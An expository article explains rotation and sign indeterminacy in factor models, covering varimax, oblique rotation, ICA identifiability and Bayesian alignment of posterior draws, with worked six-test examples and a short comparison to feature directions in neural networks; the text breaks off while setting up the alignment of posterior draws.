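# Rotation and sign indeterminacy in factor models and in the learned features of neural networks

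## Why does a factor model fit equally well after its factors are rotated or flipped?

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains the correlations among many measured variables by a few hidden variables, called factors. The psychologist Charles Spearman devised it in 1904 for a single factor, and Louis Thurstone and others later extended it to several, as the textbook chapter *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* recounts. Spearman had noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in unrelated ones, and he attributed this to one general mental ability. Biologists, economists and market researchers now use the method too.

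A factor model with two or more factors has no unique solution. Rotating the hidden axes and adjusting the weights to match produces a model that fits the data exactly as well, which is called rotation indeterminacy. Reversing an axis, so that high values become low ones, also leaves the fit unchanged, and this special case is called sign indeterminacy. A similar doubt applies to artificial neural networks, in which researchers look for directions that represent concepts. If a network would work just as well with its internal axes rotated, a direction found in it may be an accident of training.

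### The model and the proof

Suppose that a researcher gives p tests to a large number of people. Write y for the column of p scores that one person obtains, after subtracting the average score on each test. The linear Gaussian factor model is

y = Λf + ε

Here f is a column of q factors, with q smaller than p. The matrix Λ has p rows and q columns and holds the loadings: the entry in row r and column j is the weight with which factor j enters test r. The last term, ε, holds whatever is peculiar to each test, including measurement error. The model assumes that the factors are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance one. It also assumes that the errors are normal, independent of the factors and of each other, each with its own variance. A diagonal matrix Σ collects those error variances. The covariance matrix of the scores is then

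Cov(y) = ΛΛᵀ + Σ

Because Σ is diagonal, it adds only to the variances of individual tests, so every correlation between two different tests comes from ΛΛᵀ. *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras, 2022) calls this the crucial characteristic of factor models.

Now take any orthogonal matrix R with q rows and columns, that is, any matrix for which RRᵀ = RᵀR = I, the identity matrix. Geometrically, such a matrix rotates or reflects space while preserving all lengths and angles. Replace the loadings Λ by ΛR and the factors f by Rᵀf. Two lines show that nothing observable changes:

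(ΛR)(Rᵀf) = Λ(RRᵀ)f = Λf

(ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ + Σ = Λ(RRᵀ)Λᵀ + Σ = ΛΛᵀ + Σ

The first line shows that the factors contribute exactly what they did before to each person's scores, and the second shows that the covariance matrix is the same. The new factors Rᵀf also meet the model's assumptions, since they are still normal with covariance RᵀR = I. Because a normal distribution with mean zero depends only on its covariance matrix, the old and new versions assign the same probability to every possible data set. Testing more people would therefore not reduce this ambiguity, although it would reduce ordinary estimation error.

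Requiring the factors to be independent and have variance one is itself a convention. A hidden variable has no natural unit, so doubling a factor's scale and halving its loadings doesn't change the fit. If a researcher also allowed the factors to correlate, R could be any invertible matrix, with its inverse applied to the factors, and even more solutions would fit equally well.

A factor model fits equally well after a factor and its column of loadings are both multiplied by −1, because the two minus signs cancel. Romeijn and Williamson (2018), in *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling*, give a toy example of sign indeterminacy in which the probability of passing a test equals ξ², where ξ may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The values 0.5 and −0.5 both give a probability of one quarter, so no run of passes and failures could favour one over the other.

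### Six tests and two readings

In a simple example with six tests, three verbal tests each load 0.8 on factor 1 and zero on factor 2, and three mathematical tests each load zero on factor 1 and 0.8 on factor 2. Every test has an error variance of 0.36, so its total variance is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 and covariances are also correlations. Two verbal tests then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, as do two mathematical tests, while a verbal and a mathematical test do not correlate. The natural interpretation is that the tests measure two separate abilities.

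A 45-degree rotation of the axes uses the matrix R with rows (0.707, −0.707) and (0.707, 0.707). It changes every loading to plus or minus 0.566, since 0.8 × 0.707 = 0.566.

| Tests | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 1 after rotation | Factor 2 after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three verbal | 0.8 | 0 | 0.566 | −0.566 |
| Three mathematical | 0 | 0.8 | 0.566 | 0.566 |

The correlations are the same as before: 0.566² + 0.566² = 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 between two verbal tests, and 0.32 − 0.32 = 0 between a verbal and a mathematical test. But the factors now have a different interpretation. All six tests load equally on the first factor, which looks like general ability, and the second factor contrasts people who lean towards mathematics with those who lean towards words.

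Rotation also leaves each person's expected test scores unchanged. Someone one unit above average in verbal ability and exactly average in mathematical ability has factor values (1, 0) on the original axes and (0.707, −0.707) on the rotated ones. Both pairs give expected verbal scores of 0.8 and expected mathematical scores of zero.

Other angles fit as well as 45 degrees. A 30-degree rotation gives loadings of 0.693 and −0.4 for the verbal tests and 0.4 and 0.693 for the mathematical ones. The correlations are again identical, but the new factors have no obvious interpretation. Most psychologists would prefer the original axes, and would find "general ability" a strained name for a factor that leaves verbal and mathematical scores uncorrelated. They would prefer the original axes because each test loads strongly on few factors and near zero on the rest, a pattern Thurstone called simple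 structure. Model fit gives no reason to prefer this pattern. Varimax, the most common rotation method, and independent component analysis (ICA) each add a criterion from outside the Gaussian model to choose among the angles.

### How large the freedom is

For two factors, a single angle describes every rotation. For q factors, the matrix R has q² entries, and the condition RRᵀ = I imposes q(q+1)/2 separate equations on them, because RRᵀ is symmetric. That leaves q(q−1)/2 entries that can vary continuously, which is one for two factors, three for three factors and 45 for ten. Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras subtract this same quantity when they count the free parameters of the covariance matrix as p + pq − q(q−1)/2, where p is the number of observed variables. The six-test model has six error variances and twelve loadings, but only 17 free parameters rather than 18, because the data cannot determine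 the rotation angle.

This continuum contains a much smaller set, the signed permutations, which can reorder the axes and reverse any of them. The matrix of a signed permutation has exactly one nonzero entry, either 1 or −1, in each row and column. There are 2^q·q! signed permutations of q factors, because the axes can be put in q! orders and each order has 2^q choices of sign. That gives eight for two factors and 3,715,891,200 for ten. Of the eight, four are rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the other four are reflections, which no rotation can reproduce.

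A continuous rotation, such as a turn of 45 degrees, can remove the grouping of the tests into verbal and mathematical, while a signed permutation keeps the grouping and changes only the labels. Factor 1 may become factor 2, or verbal ability may become verbal inability, with every loading negative. This is harmless for a researcher with a single fitted model, since the columns can take any order and a minus sign is easy to interpret. It causes problems when researchers compare or average several fits. If half of the fits give a test a loading of 0.8 and the other half −0.8, the average is zero, and the test appears to have nothing to do with the factor. Bayesian statisticians routinely face this problem because their algorithms draw thousands of loading matrices from the range of plausible ones.

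A criterion that favors simple structure usually stops the factors from being rotated continuously, but still allows signed permutations, which reorder the factors or flip their signs. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) doubt that this remaining freedom can be removed in general, because there is no reasonable way to prescribe an order or a sign for hidden variables. In their example, a model might measure an object's horizontal position equally well from left to right or from right to left.

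### What the data do settle

Rotating the factors doesn't change the covariance matrix or anything that depends only on it, including predictions of one test from the others. In the six-test example, the best linear prediction of the first verbal score is 0.39 times the sum of the other two verbal scores, with no weight on mathematics, whichever axes the researcher chooses. Poworoznek, Ferrari and Dunson (2021), in *Efficiently resolving rotational ambiguity in Bayesian matrix sampling with matching*, similarly explain that the ambiguity doesn't harm estimates of the covariance but prevents inference about the loadings and the groups of variables that the loadings suggest.

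The subspace spanned by the columns of Λ is also fixed. In the example, it is the plane in the six-dimensional space of scores where the three verbal entries are equal and the three mathematical entries are equal. The columns (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) span that plane, and so do the two rotated columns. Each test can also be pictured as an arrow in the space of factors, with its loadings as coordinates. The lengths of the arrows and the angles between them are fixed, and only the orientation of the whole set of arrows relative to the axes can change.

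This assumes that the data can separate ΛΛᵀ from Σ, which is a different problem from rotation. Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras cite a result that Σ is unique for almost every set of loadings if the number of factors is below a bound that depends on the number of tests. For six tests the bound is three, so a model with two factors meets the condition. Poworoznek and colleagues note that a single factor must have nonzero loadings on at least three tests, and each factor in the example has exactly three.

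Romeijn and Williamson argue that the orientation of the axes matters even when it doesn't affect covariances or predictions, because different parameter values give the hidden variable a different causal role. Suppose that the six scores arise from two biological causes, one of which raises all of them equally, while the other raises the mathematical scores and lowers the verbal ones. A drug that acts only on the first cause would raise all six scores. If the causes were instead separate verbal and mathematical abilities, a drug that acts on only one of them would raise just three. Models that fit the existing scores equally well can therefore imply different effects of an intervention.

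Romeijn and Williamson suggest using such interventions to choose between solutions that fit equally well. They use a simpler model in which one hidden yes-or-no variable, depression, accounts for the link between fear and loathing. Without an intervention, the data give three frequencies for five unknown parameters. A treatment that changes how common depression is, but not how it affects fear and loathing, adds three frequencies and only one unknown. The six equations then have a unique solution, except for a mirror image in which "depressed" and "not depressed" are swapped. The data don't settle this choice of sign, so excluding the mirror image requires outside knowledge, here the assumption that the treatment helps.

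### Factor scores are a separate problem

Psychologists often want to know a person's factor score, which is where that person stands on a factor, for instance to select someone for a job or assign a treatment. The data do not determine these scores, even if the loadings are known exactly. Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, says that the statistician E. B. Wilson discovered this almost a century ago and complains that few textbooks mention it.

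This happens because there are fewer equations than unknowns. Each person in the example has six scores, which give six equations, but the model has eight unknowns for that person (two factors and six errors). *Generalized Linear Factor Score Regression* (Andersson and Yang-Wallentin, 2020) writes the factor scores as the sum of a part that the test scores determine and a part that can take infinitely many forms. For verbal ability, the determined part is 0.351 times the sum of the three verbal scores. The other part can be any variable that has the right variance and is uncorrelated with the tests.

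How much is free depends on the tests. For p tests with equal loadings λ on one factor, Beauducel and Hilger (2023), in *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?*, give the share of the factor's variance that the best score captures as

P² = p / (λ⁻² + p − 1)

Three tests with loadings of 0.8 determine 3 / (1.5625 + 2), or about 0.84, of the factor's variance. The remaining 0.16 comes from the free part. Reversing the sign of the free part gives a second set of scores that fits the model equally well but correlates with the first at only 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. Someone slightly above average on one set could well be below average on the other.

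Score indeterminacy does not come from rotation, since it arises even with a single factor, where there is nothing to rotate. Unlike rotation indeterminacy, it shrinks as the researcher adds tests. Ten tests with loadings of 0.8 would bring P² to about 0.95. Romeijn and Williamson adopt a Bayesian view, on which the score problem disappears once the model includes a full probability distribution over the hidden variables. Each person then has a definite distribution of possible scores. In the example, the variance of that distribution is still 0.16, so the uncertainty about the individual remains, although the Bayesian description of it is less troubling.

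### Directions in neural networks, and three things to want from them

An artificial neural network passes each input, such as a sentence or an image, through a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for that input, called the activation. A feature direction is a direction in the space of activations that researchers take to represent one concept, such as the language of a text, so that an activation's position along it indicates how strongly the concept is present. Activations correspond to the test scores in factor analysis, feature directions to the columns of loadings, and the amounts of each concept to the factors. Some researchers search for feature directions with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to reconstruct activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set.

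Training a network involves random choices, such as the initial values of its weights, and a number called the seed determines these choices. Two training runs that differ only in their seeds are similar to two fits of a factor model to the same data, so comparing them can help show how much of the result is arbitrary. But the proof above does not automatically apply to neural networks, because it assumes a linear model and factors whose distribution is unchanged by rotation, and a neural network need not satisfy either assumption.

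Nelson and colleagues separate two properties that earlier work on networks tended to conflate. Statistical identifiability means that independent fits to the same data give the same answer, up to a stated class of transformations. The loadings of a factor model are statistically identifiable up to orthogonal matrices, provided that Σ is unique. Structural identifiability means that the fitted answer matches the hidden variables that generated the data, again up to a stated class of transformations. In their words, statistical identifiability makes representations consistent and structural identifiability makes them consistently "correct". Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, since fits that all match the truth must match each other. The converse is false, so showing that consistent fits match the truth requires assumptions about how the data arose.

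A third property is interpretability. A direction is interpretable if someone can say what it stands for. The six tests show that an interpretable factor need not be a real cause. Suppose the two biological causes described earlier produce the scores, and a researcher always rotates to simple structure. With enough data, every fit will return a verbal factor and a mathematical factor, apart from differences in order and sign. These factors are reproducible and easy to name, but neither is one of the causes that produced the scores. A direction in a neural network can also be interpretable without being reproducible, when it is easy to name after one training run but has no counterpart after the next.

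## What singles out one rotation from all the others?

To choose one rotation, a researcher must add an assumption that the Gaussian factor model does not contain. Some assumptions are about the loadings, such as that the columns are orthogonal, that certain entries are zero, or that as many entries as possible are small. A researcher can also assume that the factors follow a distribution that is not the same in every direction. The chosen axes match the hidden variables that produced the data only if the assumption is true of those variables.

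### Ranking the factors by strength

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces correlated variables with uncorrelated combinations of them. The first combination has the largest possible variance, the second has the largest variance that remains, and so on. A factor analyst can borrow this idea by requiring the columns of Λ to be orthogonal to each other and to have different lengths:

ΛᵀΛ = D

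Here D is a diagonal matrix whose entries decrease from first to last. Each entry is the sum of the squared loadings in one column of Λ, which is the variance that factor contributes across all the tests. Multiplying both sides of ΛᵀΛ = D on the left by Λ gives ΛΛᵀΛ = ΛD. Each column of Λ is therefore an eigenvector of ΛΛᵀ, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the matching entry of D is its eigenvalue, the amount of stretching. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are unique apart from their length and sign. Since D fixes the lengths and the order, only the signs remain free.

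The six verbal and mathematical tests do not meet this condition, because both columns of Λ have the same squared length, 3 × 0.64 = 1.92. ΛᵀΛ is therefore 1.92 times the identity matrix and stays the same after any rotation, so it cannot be used to choose one rotation over another.

Breaking the tie can produce unexpected axes. Suppose that each verbal test also loads 0.1 on mathematical ability, and each mathematical test 0.1 on verbal ability. Verbal and mathematical tests then correlate at 0.16 instead of zero. The only axes with orthogonal loading columns are a general factor, on which all six tests load 0.636, and a contrast with loadings of 0.495 and −0.495. This weak correlation has turned the axes by 45 degrees, although the abilities behind the scores have hardly changed. Real causes need not have orthogonal loadings, so this rule is better suited to summarising data than to finding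 causes.

In a finite sample, nearly equal eigenvalues are almost as much of a problem as exactly equal ones, because sampling error then largely determines the axes. According to *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026), this method recovers the rotation, up to signs, when the gap between eigenvalues is large compared with the error in the estimated matrix.

Giving the factors unequal variances is not enough. Let the factors have a diagonal covariance matrix Ψ with unequal entries, so that Cov(y) = ΛΨΛᵀ + Σ. Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras write that the posterior distribution of the loadings, which describes how plausible each value is given the data and prior assumptions, is then free of rotational ambiguity. But the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the data, still has the ambiguity. For any orthogonal matrix R, define new loadings

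Λ\* = ΛΨ^½RΨ^−½

The covariance that the factors contribute is then the same as before:

Λ\*ΨΛ\*ᵀ = ΛΨ^½(RRᵀ)Ψ^½Λᵀ = ΛΨΛᵀ

The formula rescales the factors to equal variance, rotates them, and restores the original variances. For example, suppose verbal tests load 0.4 on verbal ability, which has variance 4, and mathematical tests load 0.8 on mathematical ability, which has variance 1. After a 45-degree rotation, the verbal tests have loadings of 0.283 and −0.566 on the two new factors, and the mathematical tests have loadings of 0.283 and 0.566. The covariances are unchanged: 4 × 0.08 + 0.32 = 0.64 between two verbal tests, and zero between a verbal and a mathematical test. A Bayesian prior might favour some of these solutions, but then the prior, rather than the data, would determine the rotation. Unequal variances fix the axes only if the columns of Λ must also be orthogonal and equally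 long, in which case Ψ takes over the role of D.

### Fixing some loadings at zero

A researcher can instead decide before fitting that certain loadings are zero. A rotation of q factors has q(q−1)/2 free angles, so at least that many restrictions are needed. In 1956 Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin suggested a lower-triangular pattern, in which the first test loads only on factor 1, the second only on factors 1 and 2, and so on, with test q and all later tests free to load on every factor. This pattern still allows sign changes, so in 1996 John Geweke and Guofu Zhou also required the q diagonal loadings to be positive.

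Under this pattern, the order of the tests matters. With two factors, the pattern's single zero forces the first axis to point along the first test's arrow in factor space. If the first test measures only verbal ability, the axes are the verbal and mathematical ones. If it is a word problem that draws equally on both abilities, factor 1 becomes a general factor. If it hardly depends on either ability, its arrow is so short that noise determines the arrow's direction.

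Some loading matrices cannot take this form. Frühwirth-Schnatter, Hosszejni and Lopes (2023), in *When it counts*, give an example with the same pattern as the six tests, with the three verbal tests listed first. The first test forces factor 1 to be verbal ability. The second test must then load positively on factor 2, but it is purely verbal, so its loading there is zero. Alternating verbal and mathematical tests would solve the problem, but a researcher usually doesn't know a suitable order in advance. Imposing the form on an unsuitable order can bias the estimated covariance matrix, so the restriction then affects more than the choice of axes. Poworoznek and colleagues cite earlier work in which fixing different loadings at zero produced solutions that were not rotations of each other, or prevented the fitting algorithm from converging.

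Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues propose a more flexible pattern, the generalised lower-triangular form. It requires only that each column's first nonzero loading be in a different row. The researcher doesn't have to choose these rows. In the six-test example, they are row 1 for the verbal factor and row 4 for the mathematical one. After a 30-degree rotation, both columns would start with a nonzero loading in row 1, which the rule forbids. Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues prove that the data determine a unique matrix of this form, up to signed permutations, if Σ is unique. They also prove that any loading matrix with linearly independent columns can be rotated into this form, so the form places no restriction on the covariance matrix. The form still depends on the order of the tests, since a word problem listed first would again define the first factor.

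Σ is unique only if each factor has at least three nonzero loadings. Without the sixth test, the two remaining mathematical tests have only one covariance between them, 0.64, which could come from loadings of 0.8 and 0.8 or of 0.9 and 0.711. Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues extend this minimum to a counting rule in which any two columns together must have nonzero loadings in at least five rows, any three in at least seven, and so on. For generalised lower-triangular matrices, the rule guarantees a unique Σ except in rare special cases. *Sparse Bayesian factor analysis when the number of factors is unknown* (2023) uses the same form and rule when the researcher must also estimate the number of factors.

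Two factors need only one zero to fix the rotation, and that zero is a convention. The six-test pattern has six, and the other five are a hypothesis that data could contradict. Confirmatory factor analysis takes this approach, using theory to specify the pattern and the fit to test it. Browne (2001), in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, observes that researchers often respond to a bad fit by modifying the pattern until the fit improves. He thinks they would then do better to fit the model without fixed zeros and rotate it.

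### Simple structure and varimax

Thurstone wanted to find out which loadings were zero rather than assume it in advance, so he proposed choosing the rotation with the fewest nonzero loadings in each row. Rohe and Zeng (2020) recount in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that he was surprised statisticians objected so strongly to such a simple idea.

One argument for his proposal is that simple structure is unlikely to arise by chance. A single free angle can usually bring one chosen loading to zero, but if it brings six to zero at once, there is probably a reason. The two biological causes considered earlier, one general and one contrasting, could also produce the six-test pattern, but only if they were equally strong on every test, whereas separate verbal and mathematical abilities would produce the zeros whatever their strengths.

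Thurstone could not prove that a simple structure was unique, but he listed five conditions that he thought were probably sufficient for uniqueness. Every row of the loading matrix should have at least one zero, and every column at least as many zeros as there are factors. For any two columns, several tests should load on one but not the other, and few should load on both. With four or more factors, many tests should load on neither. He rotated the axes by hand while looking at plots, which according to Browne could take weeks or months. Rotating by hand also let researchers use what they knew about the tests, so two researchers could reach different answers.

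Computers made it practical to maximise a formula instead. Kaiser (1958), in *The Varimax Criterion for Analytic Rotation in Factor Analysis*, introduced the one that became standard. Varimax chooses the orthogonal rotation that maximises

V = Σⱼ [ (1/p) Σᵣ λᵣⱼ⁴ − ( (1/p) Σᵣ λᵣⱼ² )² ]

where λᵣⱼ is the loading of test r on factor j after rotation. The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared loadings in column j. It is large when some loadings in the column are large and the others are close to zero.

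On the original axes of the six-test example, each column has three squared loadings of 0.64 and three of zero. Their mean is 0.32 and their variance is 0.2048 − 0.1024 = 0.1024, so V = 0.2048 for the two columns together. After a 45-degree rotation, every squared loading is 0.32 and V = 0. For a rotation by θ, V = 0.2048 cos²(2θ), which gives 0.0512 at 30 degrees. V is largest at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so maximizing it determines the axes up to a signed permutation.

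Kaiser also rescaled the rows to equal length before rotating, because the factors explain some tests better than others. V depends on fourth powers, so without rescaling, a test with 60 percent of its variance explained by the factors would count four times as much as one with 30 percent. He argued that the real aim of rotation was to find factors that stay the same when tests are added or removed, and he proved that his method achieves this for two groups of tests that each load on one factor. Kiers (2016), commenting on the paper, points out that the result does not extend beyond two factors. The proof also works for any criterion based on the variances within columns, so it does not support varimax in particular.

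Varimax can miss a simple structure that exists. Thurstone computed 26 nonlinear functions of three measurements of hypothetical boxes, then recovered the measurements by rotating the factors by hand. Browne reports that varimax fails on these data because most of the variables depend on more than one measurement. Other formulas do better with some complicated patterns. *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using Lᵖ Losses and Related Inference Problems* (2022) studies rotations that minimise a sum of powers of the absolute loadings. For the six tests, the sum with the first power is 4.8 on the original axes and 6.79 after a 45-degree rotation.

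Data can also have more than one simple structure. Suppose the researcher adds three tests that load 0.566 on both factors and three that load −0.566 and 0.566. The original axes give six zeros, from the old tests, and axes at 45 degrees also give six, from the new ones. V is 0.1024 at every angle, so varimax gives no reason to prefer either set of axes. Kaufmann and Pape (2024), in *Bayesian (non-)unique sparse factor modelling*, show a similar case in which varimax gives a rotation between two sparse solutions and finds neither. They found several sparse solutions in data on US inflation by sector and on economic growth by country, and each could suggest a different interpretation of the weaker factors.

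### Correlated factors and the general factor

Kaiser designed varimax partly to avoid producing a general factor, and critics object that it can hide a real one. An earlier criterion, quartimax, maximises the sum of the fourth powers of the loadings. Kaiser complained that it often produced a general factor because nothing stopped every test from loading heavily on the same column. Varimax rewards contrast within each column, so a column of equal loadings contributes nothing to V.

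Suppose a general ability dominates. All six tests load 0.7 on it, while the verbal tests load 0.2 on a weaker second factor and the mathematical tests load −0.2. Two tests from the same group then correlate at 0.53, and two from different groups at 0.45. The table shows three solutions that fit these correlations exactly.

| | General and contrast factors | After varimax | After oblique rotation |
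|---|---|---|---|
| Loadings of verbal tests | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.636, 0.354 | 0.728, 0 |
| Loadings of mathematical tests | 0.7, −0.2 | 0.354, 0.636 | 0, 0.728 |
| Correlation between the factors | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |

The general and contrast factors have V = 0, the lowest possible value, while the verbal and mathematical factors in the second solution have V = 0.039, the highest. Quartimax would produce the general factor here. After varimax, a reader would see two uncorrelated abilities, although tests in different groups correlate almost as strongly as tests in the same group. The only sign of the general ability is that every test loads on both factors.

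Oblique rotation, the third solution in the table, allows the factors to correlate. Thurstone favoured it because he thought real abilities were correlated. The matrix R then needs only to be invertible. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) describes this change as relaxing the requirement that the factors' covariance matrix be the identity, while still requiring its diagonal entries to be one. Each axis can then turn separately. In the example, one axis points along the verbal tests and the other along the mathematical ones, which gives perfect simple structure. The general ability reappears as the correlation of 0.85 between the factors.

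Allowing factors to correlate doubles the number of free angles, from q(q−1)/2 to q(q−1), so the data or the researcher must supply more zeros to determine the axes. In early computer methods, two axes could also move together until the factors were nearly identical, a problem called factor collapse. Robert Jennrich and Paul Sampson solved this problem in 1966 by optimising the loadings of the correlated factors directly. Poworoznek and colleagues still prefer orthogonal rotation for comparing many fits, because oblique solutions are not necessarily comparable. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the loadings are unique, whether or not the factors are correlated and whichever rotation formula the researcher uses.

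A researcher can also include a general factor from the start. *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis* describes a bi-factor model, in which every test loads on a general factor and each group of tests has its own factor. Six tests in two groups are too few to determine the loadings in this model. If the general loadings are 0.671 for all tests, a researcher could multiply those of the verbal tests by 1.05 and divide those of the mathematical tests by 1.05. The correlations between the groups would not change, and adjusting the loadings on the group factors could preserve the correlations within each group. A third group of tests would remove this freedom.

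### Factors that are not Gaussian

Rotating independent Gaussian factors with equal variances does not change their joint distribution. For two factors, the probability density is proportional to exp(−(f₁² + f₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell proved in 1860 that the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables with this property.

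Now suppose that two independent abilities are uniformly distributed, so that all values between a minimum and a maximum are equally common. If we plot people by their two abilities, they fill a square. Turning the axes by 45 degrees lines them up with the square's diagonals. The new coordinates are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because someone at the far end of one diagonal must be near zero on the other. A researcher could detect the rotation from this dependence, even though the rotation leaves the covariance matrix unchanged.

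Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this information. In its simplest form the model is x = Az, where x holds the measured variables, z holds an equal number of independent hidden variables called sources, and A is an invertible matrix. There is no error term. ICA often begins by whitening the data, which means finding a matrix W such that Wx has the identity matrix as its covariance. If each source has variance one, then

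Cov(Wx) = (WA)(WA)ᵀ = I

so WA is an orthogonal matrix. Whitening has used all the information in the covariances and left only a rotation or reflection unknown. The second step searches for the rotation that makes the components as independent as possible.

Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that the sources can be recovered uniquely, up to their order, scale and sign, if at most one of them is Gaussian. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) states that the converse holds, since two Gaussian sources could be rotated into each other without changing the data.

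The proof relies on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem: if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a nonzero weight in both must be Gaussian. Suppose that an orthogonal matrix C turns the true sources z into other independent components, Cz, and that C is not a signed permutation. Then some source enters two of the components, so it must be Gaussian. Because the dot product of any two rows of C is zero, the same two components must share at least one other source to cancel the first one's contribution. That source must also be Gaussian, which contradicts the assumption that at most one source is Gaussian.

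*Estimation of Independent Component Analysis Systems* (2025) notes that ICA still needs a convention for order, scale and sign. Setting every variance to one fixes the scale but leaves the order and signs undetermined, as they are after varimax. But ICA gives stronger grounds for thinking that the real hidden variables have been found, because its uniqueness follows from a property of those variables rather than from a preference for simple loadings.

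A factor model also contains measurement error. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that the sources remain identifiable when this error is Gaussian, even if it is correlated across variables. The columns of A must be linearly independent, and each source must be "Gaussian-free", meaning it is not the sum of some other variable and independent Gaussian noise. If a source had such a Gaussian part, there would be no way to tell whether that part belonged to the source or to the measurement error.

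The main drawback of ICA is that it assumes the sources are independent, which is much stronger than assuming they are uncorrelated. If two abilities share a cause, such as years of schooling, they are not independent, and the theorem does not apply. The uniqueness result also assumes unlimited data. If the sources are close to Gaussian, the differences between rotations are slight, and finding the right one requires a large sample.

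### When varimax estimates real axes

Rohe and Zeng argue that varimax has done much the same thing as ICA since 1958. Textbook writers say that rotation is arbitrary but also report that rotated factors often make more sense, which Rohe and Zeng call an enigma. They resolve it by pointing out that the textbook proof assumes Gaussian factors and showing that varimax estimates the real axes for many non-Gaussian ones.

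Their method applies PCA to a data table, for example one with a row per document and a column per word. The components are approximately the true factors after whitening and an unknown rotation. PCA finds them using only variances and covariances, but the components keep the rest of the shape of the factors' distribution. Varimax then rotates the components themselves, whereas psychologists usually apply it to loadings.

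The method relies on kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. A Gaussian variable has a kurtosis of 3. Variables with a higher value, called leptokurtic, have more extreme values and usually more values near the centre. For two independent factors with variance one and kurtoses κ₁ and κ₂, an axis at angle θ has

kurtosis − 3 = cos⁴θ (κ₁ − 3) + sin⁴θ (κ₂ − 3)

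Rotating two factors with a kurtosis of 9 by 45 degrees gives mixtures with a kurtosis of 6. Varimax maximises fourth powers, so it finds the true axes. For uniform factors, the kurtosis is 1.8 on the true axes and 2.4 at 45 degrees, so varimax gives the 45-degree axes instead. ICA methods that search for any departure from the Gaussian would still find the true axes.

Rohe and Zeng assume that the factors are independent, leptokurtic and scaled to variance one, and that the rows are independent draws from the same distribution. If that distribution is known exactly, varimax then recovers the factors, except for their order and signs. They also prove that the estimates converge on the true values as a noisy table gains both rows and columns, even if most entries are zero, as long as the share of nonzero entries does not shrink too quickly.

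Rohe and Zeng also connect kurtosis to simple structure. Any variable that equals zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, is leptokurtic if its kurtosis is defined. So when Thurstone looked for zeros, he was also checking whether the axes could be found. In plots of pairs of factors, he looked for "radial streaks", which appear when most points lie near one axis or the other. Rohe and Zeng found such streaks among eight principal components of 300,000 *New York Times* articles, and varimax aligned the streaks with the axes.

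The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the six-test example, only half of the loadings in each column are zero, too few for the five-sixths rule. The loadings are not independent draws either, because a test that loads on one factor never loads on the other. Varimax still finds the verbal and mathematical axes. Rohe and Zeng prove separately that the method works in a similar case, networks in which each person belongs to exactly one group, if the researcher doesn't subtract the averages first.

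Independence is harder to justify in some of Rohe and Zeng's other applications. In a common model of text, the shares of a document devoted to different topics must add up to one, so a larger share for one topic leaves less for the rest. Rohe and Zeng restore independence by letting document lengths vary more, in a specific way. In *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, Han and Zhang (2022) examine what happens when the number of factors grows or their kurtosis approaches 3, and derive conditions under which varimax succeeds or fails.

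The case for real axes is weaker for mental tests than for newspaper articles, because abilities tend to be correlated and test scores are often roughly Gaussian. A researcher can plot the estimated factors to look for streaks. But Thurstone warned that when the points fill a circle evenly, no placement of the axes is convincing unless an interpretation happens to seem right.

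## How does post-processing align thousands of posterior draws?

Varimax sets the axes for one loading matrix, but a Bayesian analysis produces thousands of matrices. The averages and ranges of the loadings' posterior distribution usually have no formula, so statisticians estimate them with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), an algorithm that moves from one plausible set of values to the next and spends more time where the posterior probability is higher. Each set of values the researcher keeps is called a draw. A loading's average over all draws is its estimate, and the spread of the draws measures the estimate's uncertainty.

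Averaging fails when the draws use different axes, because a loading of 0.8 in one draw and its flipped copy of −0.8 in another cancel out. Statisticians call this change of sign sign switching. Two columns can also swap positions between draws, which is called label switching. If the prior treats all directions alike, as a normal prior with equal variances does, the axes can also rotate by any angle.

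The documentation of the R package BayesianEFA has an example with simulated scores of 300 people on six tests. Three tests load 0.7 on one factor and the other three load 0.7 on a second. Before alignment, all twelve loadings average between −0.06 and 0.01 across the draws, with standard deviations of about 0.5. Free rotation should produce this result, because if the axes turn through every angle equally often, a loading of length 0.7 becomes 0.7 cos θ, which has mean zero and standard deviation 0.7/√2, or 0.495. After alignment, the six large loadings average between 0.67 and 0.80, with standard deviations between 0.04 and 0.05.

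Foo and Shim (2021), in *A Comparison of Bayesian Inference Techniques for Sparse Factor Analysis*, use a prior under which many loadings are exactly zero, which leaves only signed permutations as equivalent solutions. Their algorithm rarely moves between these solutions because it updates the loadings and the factors in separate steps, and flipping the sign of a column of loadings while its factor stays the same would ruin the fit. But chains that start from different values can settle on different signed permutations, so the researcher still has to align the chains before combining them.

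### Turning each draw towards a reference

Christian Aßmann, Jens Boysen-Hogrefe and Markus Pape proposed in 2016 to let the algorithm run without constraints and then rotate each draw to match a reference matrix Λ\*. For draw Λ⁽ᵗ⁾, the task is to find the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

‖Λ⁽ᵗ⁾R − Λ\*‖²

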